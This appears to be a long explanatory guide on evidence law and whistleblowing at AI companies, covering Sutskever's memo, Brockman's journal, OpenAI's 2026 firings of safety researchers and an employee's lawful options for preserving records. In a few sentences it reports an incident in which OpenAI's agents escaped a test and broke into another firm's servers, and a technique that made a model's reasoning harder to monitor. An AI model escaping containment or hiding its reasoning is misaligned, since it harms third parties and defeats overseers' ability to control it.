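Whoever offers a document must also authenticate it, which means giving the court enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the document is what they say it is. This test is easy to pass, because the engineer can testify that she wrote the note on the date it bears. The company can still argue to the jury that she backdated it, and the date on a computer file is weak evidence because anyone can change a computer's clock. That argument would be hard to sustain if her lawyer received a copy that same week.

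A screenshot can also leave out part of a conversation, because the person who takes it decides where it begins and ends. If the engineer offers part of a conversation as evidence, the company may ask the court to admit any other part that the jury should in fairness see at the same time. If the rest has expired, the two sides may have only their memories as evidence of what it said.

To prove what a document contained, a party normally has to produce the original, but an accurate printout of an electronic message counts as an original, and a reliable copy is usually just as good. If all the originals of a message have been lost or destroyed, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of its contents, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed them in bad faith. The rule also allows such evidence if the opponent had the original, knew that its contents would be in dispute, and failed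 to produce it.

So the engineer could tell a jury what her manager wrote in a Signal message that expired in April. The rule removes only the objection that the original is missing. She must still overcome a hearsay objection, which she can do here because the message was her manager's own statement about his work.

Much depends on who let the message disappear and why. If it was deleted by a one-week timer that her manager had set for the whole team long before any dispute, the loss isn't bad faith on her part. If she set the timer herself once she was thinking of suing, she could lose the benefit of Rule 1004 and be accused of spoliation.

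Lee Seiler, a graphic artist, claimed that the giant walking machines in *The Empire Strikes Back* copied creatures he had drawn in the 1970s. He had no original drawings from before the film came out, only what he called reconstructions. The trial judge found that he had lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith, and in *Seiler v. Lucasfilm* (1986) the Ninth Circuit agreed that no jury should see the reconstructions, which left him without a case. An employee who retypes an expired chat from memory and presents it as a transcript would invite the same suspicion. She would do better to label it as her recollection and date it.

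### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Witnesses have been questioned under oath about two records from inside OpenAI. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, discussed his worries about Altman with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. One or all of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote them a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. The board dismissed Altman that November, but he returned within days.

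Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever said he wanted to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. That is a sensible use of a memo, because incidents that look trivial one at a time are hard to recall together years later. Toner also said in trial testimony that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single event.

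Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The document survived, and on 1 October 2025 Musk's lawyers showed it to Sutskever as an exhibit and questioned him about it under oath.

Sutskever had written a similar memo criticising Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and he said at the same deposition that his own lawyers had a copy. Musk's side had never asked for it. *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (MLex, 2025) quotes Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, who accepted their explanation that the public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting". He ordered Sutskever to produce it. MLex (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order on 31 October, and CTech gave the deadline as 5 November. Sending the memo by disappearing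 email delayed the request for it but did not stop the court from ordering its production.

When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo about Altman with Sutskever, she repeatedly asked how he knew what he had written. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. His source was Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.

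Another passage alleged that Brockman had in effect lost an earlier job at the payments company Stripe. Murati had told him that too. Eddy asked why he hadn't checked with Brockman, and he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

The most important passage for AI safety concerned the internal board that reviewed new models before release. Sutskever had accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought of a review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He conceded that he had believed he knew these things when he had only heard them secondhand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

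A jury couldn't rely on Sutskever for those passages, though none of this proves that the memo was wrong. Even if a court treated the memo as a statement by one of OpenAI's senior people, it would need a separate reason to admit each earlier speaker's statement despite the hearsay rule. Lightcap's reported remark about Y Combinator would be especially hard to admit, because events at another company were probably not part of his job at OpenAI.

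At the trial in Oakland in May 2026, the jury heard about the safety review from Murati herself, by video. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she said no when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Her testimony was much stronger evidence than the memo's account because Altman had made the statement to her, and because he was a defendant, his words weren't hearsay when Musk offered them against him.

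Testifying on 11 May, Sutskever confirmed that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also had to explain why he then signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He said he did it to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. If someone who wrote a critical memo later reverses course like this, an opponent will ask about it.

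The engineer's note would be harder to discredit under questioning like Eddy's if it separated what she saw from what she heard. She can swear to "I ran the test and the filter failed half the time." "Priya told me that the legal team had approved the launch" is evidence only of what Priya said, but it gives an investigator a name. If she instead writes "Legal approved the launch", she presents a rumour as something she knows, and if that proves false, it can make a jury doubt her test result as well.

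### Brockman's journal

Sutskever wrote for a small group of readers, but Brockman kept a personal journal while OpenAI's founders were arguing in 2017 about whether to create a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers obtained the journal and made it central to their case.

Local News Matters reported that Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, questioned Brockman about the entries on 4 May 2026. In one, from August 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Molo pointed out that Brockman's stake was now worth about $30 billion and asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion, which he had not. In another entry, Brockman predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". Gonzalez Rogers had already cited this evidence in January, when she refused to decide the case for OpenAI without a trial.

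Brockman said that his journal entries meant less than they seemed to. He had written that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports his explanation that he had been thinking about voting Musk off the board. This is plausible, because people do use diaries to try out ideas they later reject. But he gave the explanation almost nine years later, with a fortune at stake, and the jury could compare it with what he had written privately at the time. ABC7 News reported his testimony that the journal was deeply personal and that seeing it used in court had been "very painful".

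The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late and so did not reach his central claim, according to the Miami Herald. It therefore never had to decide what the entries meant. The trial shows that a private journal can get a case to a jury and that its author can be questioned about it for hours on the stand, but not how much weight jurors would have given it.

The journal was easy to admit as evidence because Brockman was a defendant, and the hearsay rule doesn't apply when one party offers the other's own statements against them. To offer entries that favored him, Brockman would have needed an exception, perhaps the one for state of mind. The engineer who sues her company would likewise have to argue for admitting each of her own notes, while the company could use against her almost anything relevant she had written. If she had noted in May that she was "so angry I hope the launch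 fails", its lawyers could read that line to the jury and say that her anger explained her report.

When a journal comes out in one lawsuit, parties to other lawsuits can seek it too. The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI over copyright learned of Brockman's journal from court papers that the judge in Musk's case had unsealed. Susman Godfrey (2026), a law firm representing them, told Wang that it was a work notebook and bore on whether OpenAI had copied their writing for commercial gain. OpenAI had replied that it might not be able to collect the notebook because press reports called it a personal diary. The plaintiffs answered that OpenAI didn't claim to have asked Brockman, its president, for it.

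Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI on 9 March 2026 to hand over portions of Brockman's journal. Weld (2026) reported in *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* that in May the company also had to give the copyright plaintiffs three executives' testimony from Musk's case. Brockman had written the best-known journal entries years before ChatGPT existed, during an argument about something other than copyright.

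An employee who sues should expect the same treatment of her own notes, including those in a paper diary at home. Her lawyer can't simply accept her word that they contain nothing relevant. In Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Production of Text and Social Media Messages* (2025), the judge wrote that courts strongly disfavour lawyers' "unquestioning reliance" on a client's assurance that no relevant records exist.

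A memo that an employee writes to her own lawyer for advice is usually privileged, but she can't keep it secret and also show it to the jury. If she relies on it to prove that she warned her manager in April, the company will ask to read the whole memo, and perhaps other messages to her lawyer on the same subject.

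## What do OpenAI's 2026 firings of safety researchers show?

In February 2026, OpenAI accused xAI of losing evidence through disappearing messages. That September, it dismissed three of its own safety researchers, reportedly after finding that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside researcher. Once such messages expire, neither the company nor the employee can use them to show whether she leaked a secret.

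### From a news article to three dismissals

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's agents escaped from a test and broke into another firm's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

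On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. The technique reportedly improved performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for its source. The company came to suspect the three researchers of passing details of its internal model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood, another non-profit, had examined the Hugging Face records alongside METR.

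Later that month OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their Signal chats. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, wrote that the company found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Greenblatt. In another retelling of the investigation, *إقالة باحثين في "أوبن إيه آي" بعد اكتشاف محادثات سرية* (2026), Emarat Al Youm wrote that only some of them had the setting on. The dismissals followed about a week later.

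Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, but that is the day the *Journal* broke the news. Emarat Al Youm places them in September. Korbak, posting in the second week of October, wrote that OpenAI had called him in and dismissed him "last week". Emarat Al Youm and Korbak can both be right only if the dismissals took place between Monday 28 and Wednesday 30 September, so those are the most likely dates.

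### OpenAI's account and the researchers' accounts

OpenAI has explained the firings only in general terms. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

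Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that he was being fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when. He says the company put none of this in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when Forlini asked about them. If Korbak sued, he could testify about what the head of safety told him, because the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a manager's statement when an employee offers it against the company. But the manager could contradict him, and he would have no written statement from OpenAI to support his account.

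Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. The three wrote in a joint letter published on 8 October that he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, and he called the firing "pretextual".

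Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece critical of OpenAI, she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

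All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company or leaking concerns about Astra to The Information. Greenblatt has also denied the suspicion. He knows what he received, but he isn't a neutral witness, because anyone who knowingly accepts a trade secret from someone bound to protect it can also be liable.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI investigated the three and dismissed them, or that Korbak was METR's contact. The account of the phones and the Signal chats comes from the *Journal*'s reporting. People still dispute whether any secret left the company and whether that was the real reason for the firings. The subject of the supposed leak is also uncertain. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which isn't obviously the same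 as a model design.

The records that could settle much of this are probably on OpenAI's systems, including Wang's request to the IT department, the log showing when she opened the email, the files Balesni edited, and perhaps Korbak's messages to METR. METR should have its own copies of whatever Korbak sent, but it declined to comment on the firings. The three could demand these records in discovery if they sued, but otherwise they can only describe what the records contain.

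Free Press Journal noted that the firings came weeks after a Saudi engineer at OpenAI was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. OpenAI therefore had reason not to assume that an erased conversation about its newest model was harmless. It may also have good reason to say little, since a detailed accusation could reveal the secret again or lead to a defamation claim.

### What has happened since

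On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the firings. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. No public reply is known.

The lawmakers also raised an exchange much like the one between the engineer and her manager. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not monitoring its latest models closely enough during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. OpenAI's 31 August letter to Casar about the incident did not mention those warnings, so Congress learned of them from the newspaper.

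The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened so far, and in mid-November the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

As of early December, none of the three is publicly known to have brought a legal claim, but they may still do so. A complaint to the National Labor Relations Board is due within six months, and an employee usually has three years to sue for damages under California's general whistleblower statute.

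### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had previously fired people over contacts with outsiders. In April 2024, after an internal investigation, it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to a report in The Information cited by Silicon UK. The public did not initially know what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures future AI would require, and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He said colleagues often did this and that he had first checked the document for anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought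 this was no secret, because Altman had publicly mentioned similar dates.

In his security memo, a separate document from 2023, he wrote that OpenAI's defences against foreign governments stealing its model weights and methods were badly inadequate. He showed it to colleagues and managers and later, after a serious security incident, to members of the board. He says OpenAI formally warned him for going to the board, and later told him that the memo was why it fired him over the brainstorming document instead of warning him again. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

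The law treats the two documents differently. The memo went to directors with power over the company, and a warning that someone could steal model weights might now qualify as a protected disclosure under SB 53, if he could tie it to a catastrophic risk. The brainstorming document went to private outsiders, and no general protection covered that in 2024 or covers it now. If his account is right, the memo led to his firing, but OpenAI cited the brainstorming document as grounds. If an employee sends one warning to the board and another to a friend at a research group, her employer could likewise cite the second as grounds for firing her over the first.

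Aschenbrenner had one advantage over the researchers dismissed in 2026. He and OpenAI could argue about a particular line in a document both had read, and outsiders could judge whether a date Altman had discussed publicly was a secret. If the Signal chats with Greenblatt have expired, the researchers and OpenAI have no shared text to argue about.

### An employee's own disappearing messages

People who discuss sensitive matters have good reasons to set a disappearing-message timer. It limits what a thief or hacker can read on a stolen phone, and it protects the other person in the conversation. If a colleague tells an employee that he is thinking of going to a regulator, a saved chat would expose him to anyone who inspected her phone. She may not have chosen the timer herself, since either person in a Signal chat can set it for both. A user can also turn on a default timer for every new conversation.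 So a timer proves very little about what someone was discussing.

It can still look like concealment, particularly to an employer searching for a leak. Under OpenAI's policy, using unapproved communication channels is misconduct, so the choice of app might count against an employee if the conversation concerned her work. She also can no longer show anyone what she wrote. A saved chat in which a researcher told Greenblatt "I can't discuss the design" would have been excellent evidence in her favor.

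The effect of missing messages in court depends on which side needs them as evidence. If OpenAI sued the three researchers over trade secrets, it would have to prove that they had disclosed one, and an empty chat wouldn't prove that. In a suit over the dismissals, both sides would want the messages, OpenAI to support its reason for the firings and the researchers to rebut it. If the messages expired before anyone expected a dispute, neither side automatically benefits from their loss.

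That changes once an employee expects litigation, because the duty to preserve evidence applies to her as well as the company. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that the duty begins when a lawsuit is probable or likely, not just a remote possibility. A researcher who chats with a friend at a non-profit in June doesn't have this duty. She probably does once her employer's security team asks her to unlock her phone over a suspected leak, because either she or her employer might now sue the other.

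From then on she can't let the timer run on relevant messages. Turning it off in Signal affects only later messages. Those already sent keep their old timers, so she would have to photograph the ones still on the screen. If she deletes them instead, or moves the conversation to a new chat that erases itself, the company can ask the judge for the same penalties that OpenAI sought against xAI.

Brian Herzig and his co-plaintiff sued their former employer in Arkansas for discrimination. After they had to hand over some of their texts, they installed Signal and set it to delete their messages. The judge inferred bad faith from the timing and their expertise in information technology. He imposed no penalty only because they had lost the case on other grounds.

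Nolan reported that by the start of October, California's attorney general had issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena over cybersecurity incidents and its AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. A subpoena to the company doesn't by itself bind each employee, but someone who knows about it and deletes messages about the incidents to keep them from investigators could commit a crime. OpenAI may also have to preserve work messages on its employees' phones, if other judges follow the Texas ruling that a company controls the accounts its executives use for company business. That duty would give the company a legitimate reason to ask about Signal, apart from looking for a leak.

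### Can an employer inspect a personal phone?

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not private companies. No federal law specifically forbids employers from asking to see a worker's personal phone, though breaking into one could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The federal Stored Communications Act prohibits reading messages on a provider's system without permission, and permission given under pressure may not count. In *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group* (2009), a New Jersey jury found against managers who used a hostess's password to read a private MySpace group. She testified that she feared trouble if she refused to give it. But Signal keeps messages on the phone, and courts have generally held that the Act doesn't cover messages stored there.

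California gives employees more protection. Section 980 of its Labor Code bars employers from asking workers to reveal their personal social media or open it in front of a manager. The section defines social media to include text and instant messages, so it appears to cover Signal. An employer can't fire someone for refusing a request that violates the section.

The section has an exception that closely fits OpenAI's investigation. An employer may still request material "reasonably believed to be relevant to an investigation of allegations of employee misconduct", if it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A suspected leak of model designs is such an allegation. OpenAI would need a reasonable basis for thinking that the chats with Greenblatt were relevant, and the exception wouldn't obviously let it read a researcher's messages to her family or her lawyer.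 It is also debatable whether the exception lets an employer punish a refusal, since it gives a right to "request" material.

OpenAI has relied on the employee's side of this argument. It apparently had section 980 in mind when it resisted producing its staff's direct messages on X in the New York copyright litigation. OpenAI can hold both positions, because a copyright suit against the company isn't an investigation of an employee's misconduct. But they show that OpenAI knew the law limited what it could ask for.

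California's constitution also protects privacy against private employers. Courts weigh how serious the intrusion was against the employer's reasons for it. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home had hidden a camera in an office to catch whoever was viewing pornography there at night. The state Supreme Court agreed that the camera intruded on the two women who worked in the office by day, but ruled for the employer because it had a good reason and had kept the surveillance narrow. By that reasoning, an employer could probably look at one relevant chat lawfully with the employee's consent, but would find it much harder to defend copying her entire phone. How much OpenAI's security team examined or copied from the three phones isn't public.

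### Did any law protect these contacts?

The law probably did not protect the three researchers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, said soon after the news broke that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations. Nolan quoted him as saying the law "probably shouldn't" protect such disclosures either, though Bullock withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three.

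Neither California's two statutes nor the federal trade-secret immunity covers what the three told METR and Greenblatt, who were not officials, lawyers or colleagues. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act wouldn't have helped even if Congress had passed it. British law sometimes protects a worker's disclosure to any suitable outsider, but only under the strict conditions that apply to disclosures to the press.

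The recipient's identity matters less under labour law. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workers acting together for their mutual benefit may seek support outside their workplace. The three acted together, and they might have had a case if they had told Greenblatt about impossible deadlines or pressure to approve a model. But a conversation about whether people can follow Astra's reasoning is about the product rather than their working conditions, however much it matters to safety.

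Korbak's simpler answer is that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to METR. That would be a strong defence if the company sued him, because disclosing a secret with the owner's consent isn't misappropriation. It would be less useful for getting his job back, because California employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that isn't unlawful, and firing someone for doing authorised work, whether they did it well or badly, doesn't break a whistleblower law.

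The researchers' best claim would rest on what they said inside OpenAI. According to Free Press Journal, the *Journal* described them as arguing inside the company for AI systems that people can see into and outsiders can examine. If one of them warned a manager that OpenAI was breaking SB 53 or misleading the public about a catastrophic risk, the general statute would protect that warning, whatever he later wrote to Greenblatt. Under *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), he would have the same favourable standard of proof as a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower, so he wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext.

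If the messages expired innocently, their loss could hurt OpenAI in this case, because it would have to defend the firing without the text of the conversations it objected to. But the researcher would first have to prove that he gave the internal warning, and he lost access to OpenAI's systems on the day he was fired.

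## What can an employee lawfully do, step by step?

By the time a company dismisses an employee, she has usually lost access to every record that could support her, so she has to use most of her lawful options for preserving evidence while she still works there. The safest options are to create a new record or identify an existing one. The legal risk rises if she moves company documents off the company's systems. This is general information, not legal advice, and the law varies from place to place.

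These steps are ordered only roughly from least to most risky. A written report to the SEC, for example, can give an employee stronger legal protection than a complaint to her manager, even though it feels like a bigger step.

### Ask an independent lawyer before copying anything

What an employee tells a lawyer to get legal advice is privileged, even if she never hires that lawyer. She takes little risk under her confidentiality agreement if she describes documents instead of bringing them. If she needs to show the lawyer a document to report suspected lawbreaking, federal law gives her some immunity from trade-secret claims. The lawyer can work out which law might cover her concern, and that law determines whom she can safely tell and what she would have to prove.

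The company's lawyers can't represent the employee. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to pass a complaint to the government. A large outside law firm may also have an AI developer as a client, so she should give it only the names of the parties until it has checked for a conflict of interest.

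An employee should contact her lawyer from her own phone or computer. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an assistant's emails to her lawyer were not privileged because she had sent them from a work computer that her employer had said it might inspect.

An engineer's employer may also keep and read anything she types into its AI tools. The January 2024 version of Google's Code of Conduct warns staff that the company may monitor and disclose their activity on its "corporate electronic facilities", including when it investigates suspected misconduct. That phrase is broad enough to cover an internal chatbot. If she asks the company's assistant to tidy up a complaint, she may have shown it to her employer before deciding whether to send it. If her employer makes the chatbot she uses at home, her private account is on its servers too. Conversations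 with another company's chatbot may not have the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer do. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, even though he later sent them to his lawyers.

### What support groups can and can't offer

Several non-profits help people who can't find or afford a lawyer. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with specialist organisations and with lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants offer financial support. Insiders can also use its Third Opinion service to ask independent experts about a concern anonymously, without revealing confidential information. For example, an insider might ask whether evaluators normally leave a failed run out of a published average.

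Psst, a non-profit for tech workers, runs an online "safe" where people can leave information about their employer. Psst looks for others with similar concerns about the same company, because several people are harder to ignore or single out than one.

The law treats most of these contacts as conversations with outsiders. A confidentiality agreement has no exception for a sympathetic non-profit. A conversation with an adviser who is neither a lawyer nor working for one generally isn't privileged, so the company could demand a record of it in a lawsuit. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to officials and lawyers. Disclosures to Psst's lawyers might be covered, but uploading a file to an organisation isn't clearly the same as showing it to a lawyer. Before describing anything confidential, an employee should ask whether the other person is a lawyer who is advising her. She could also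 lose the privilege over her lawyer's advice by forwarding it to a support group.

Friends and family are no safer legally. Google's Code tells staff not to tell a partner or relatives anything confidential.

### Raise the concern in writing, in a channel the company keeps

An email or a report through the compliance system will normally outlast a chat. It records the date of the warning and shows that the company received it, and a retaliation claim usually depends on both. The employee should describe the danger and name the law or public commitment she thinks the company is breaking. She can leave out technical details that the recipient already has.

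If a manager says something important in a disappearing chat, an employee can follow up by email: "I understood from today's chat that the test won't be in the report. Is that right?" She is asking an ordinary work question, and his emailed reply will be kept longer than the chat. If he answers only by phone, she can write down what he said.

The drawback of reporting internally is that the employee identifies herself. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so this figure doesn't prove that doing so is more dangerous than going to an agency. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for developers to publish their policies, cites a 2021 SEC report in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem within their organisations.

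In AIWI's interviews, a large share of insiders did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on it.

### What the companies' policies say

Only two of nine developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblower policy by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

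Under OpenAI's policy, the compliance team and experts review AI safety concerns, such as gaps in testing or launch processes, but this is not a formal investigation. If someone reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. Misconduct includes breaking AI safety laws and intentionally breaking the company's own AI safety policies. If the facts support it, an employee therefore has a good reason to report an omitted test as a possible violation of law, and not only as a safety concern. The policy sets no period for keeping reports or the documents that investigators gather. AIWI noted that it also doesn't stop OpenAI from claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report.

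Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI pointed out that other misconduct fell under policies the company had not made public. In the 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to track and investigate reports of non-compliance and to document any corrective action.

Google DeepMind relied on Google's Code instead of publishing its own whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Under the Code, staff can go to a manager, human resources, the Alphabet helpline or, if they believe someone has broken the law, a government agency. They can also write to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board about misconduct by the most senior executives. Staff can report anonymously through the helpline, but they then have to check back for questions because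 Alphabet can't contact them.

The Code refers staff to a retention policy that suggests minimum periods for keeping certain types of records. Staff must also obey a legal hold until the legal department lifts it. An engineer can ask for a hold on records about her concern, but she can't impose one.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited the published policies with offering several reporting channels, but even the best policies scored at or near zero on some measures of how companies handle reports, such as investigation standards. The reviewers also found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's treatment of whistleblowers had not matched their policies. A policy may not be enforceable in court, since most US technology companies' contracts let them dismiss staff at will. An employee can save a dated copy of a published policy in case the company later changes it.

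### Write a dated, factual memo

An employee can write a memo to preserve what she saw and heard. Courts will sometimes admit such a memo as evidence, particularly if she wrote it before she had any motive to invent a complaint. She should write it the same day if she can, and include the time and place, who was present, what she did or saw herself, and what other people told her. She should use quotation marks only for words she clearly remembers.

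She should leave out prompts that defeat a safeguard, detailed scores, model designs, users' data and any advice from a company lawyer. She doesn't need any of these to prove that a conversation took place, and each makes the memo look more like a copy of a company file. It's also best to leave out guesses about motive. If she learns more or finds a mistake, she should add a new dated entry rather than change the old one.

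The memo is best kept at home, on paper or on the employee's own device, because she would lose a copy on her work laptop the day she was dismissed. Sending her lawyer a copy the week she writes it guards against a claim that she backdated it. Keeping her questions for the lawyer in a separate document lets her use the factual memo later without giving up attorney-client privilege over those questions.

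The memo may still breach a strict agreement or come out in discovery, so she should write every line assuming the company's lawyers will read it.

### Note where the company's records are

An employee can note each record's title, date, author and location, and when the company is due to delete it, so that a regulator can ask for it specifically. A request for the results log of a particular test on a particular date is much more likely to succeed than a request for "everything about safety", which will meet delay and argument. Calendar entries, automatic test logs and earlier drafts of a document often survive after a chat has expired.

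The risk is low because she copies none of the contents, but the names of projects and internal systems may also be confidential. The list should cover only records she knows from her work. If she searches unfamiliar folders to extend it, the company can argue that she was preparing to take the records.

### Have a lawyer demand that the company preserve them

A preservation demand is a letter telling the company that a legal dispute is likely and asking it to keep particular records. It should name the people, dates and apps involved and ask the company to turn off automatic deletion. If the employee has just left, it should also ask the company not to wipe her old laptop for reuse.

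Once the company receives a preservation letter, it can no longer say it didn't expect a dispute. If relevant messages disappear afterwards, a judge will want to know why. The letter isn't a court order, and it can't recover messages that have already expired. It must be based on a realistic claim or investigation, not a vague complaint about safety.

California also lets people who expect to be party to a lawsuit ask a court for an order preserving evidence before they sue. They can't use the procedure to find out whether they have a claim.

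When the company receives a demand to preserve records, it learns that the employee has a lawyer and which records she is worried about. It may respond by restricting her access. By then, she also has a duty to preserve evidence.

### Report to an agency

An employee can report the concern to a government agency, which keeps a dated record that the company can't delete. The agency may also have the power to demand the company's original records. The right agency depends on the concern. For example, the SEC handles reports that a company misled investors, and California's Attorney General handles reports that it breached SB 53. OpenAI's policy directs staff to the Attorney General's hotline for SB 53 reports.

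The employee can describe the problem in her own words and attach her list of records. She should include a trade secret only if she needs to. She should also say what she doesn't know, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

Agencies don't promise to act, and an investigation may reveal her identity even if the agency never names her.

### Hand over documents she already lawfully holds

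Permission to open a file at work does not by itself give an employee the right to keep a copy at home. She can normally keep her contract, her pay records and letters the company sent her personally. That does not normally extend to a test report she downloaded to a private laptop. Courts look closely at who received a document, so she should show the report to a lawyer before anyone else.

An employee can get some documents by asking. Section 1198.5 of the California Labor Code entitles current and former employees to a copy of their personnel records, including those about their performance, normally within 30 days of a written request. In the UK, Google DeepMind staff can ask for the personal data their employer holds about them, which may include messages that discuss them. Anyone at the company who deletes requested data to avoid handing it over commits an offence.

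Departing employees often have to certify that they have returned or deleted everything confidential. An employee who still holds relevant files can't truthfully sign that, but deleting them first could destroy evidence. The employee's lawyer can hold the files while negotiating with the company about what to return.

In 2025, six current and former Meta researchers submitted a disclosure and documents to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025). They alleged that Meta had deleted or doctored research showing harm to children in its virtual reality and other products. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had both left the company, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

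Sattizahn (2025) told senators that the six had supplied sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. A later letter from Senator Blackburn's office cited allegations that Meta had used attorney-client privilege to conceal research and required staff to destroy data. The letter referred to numbered exhibits under code names such as "Charlie", which let senators cite a document without naming its source.

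Meta replied that the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, since the start of 2022, Fox News reported. Savage (2025) rejected Meta's account in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. Meta could have approved all those studies and still suppressed others, so the number doesn't settle the dispute. Meta had a stronger answer on deletion. It said privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Senators could use the documents to test both accounts.

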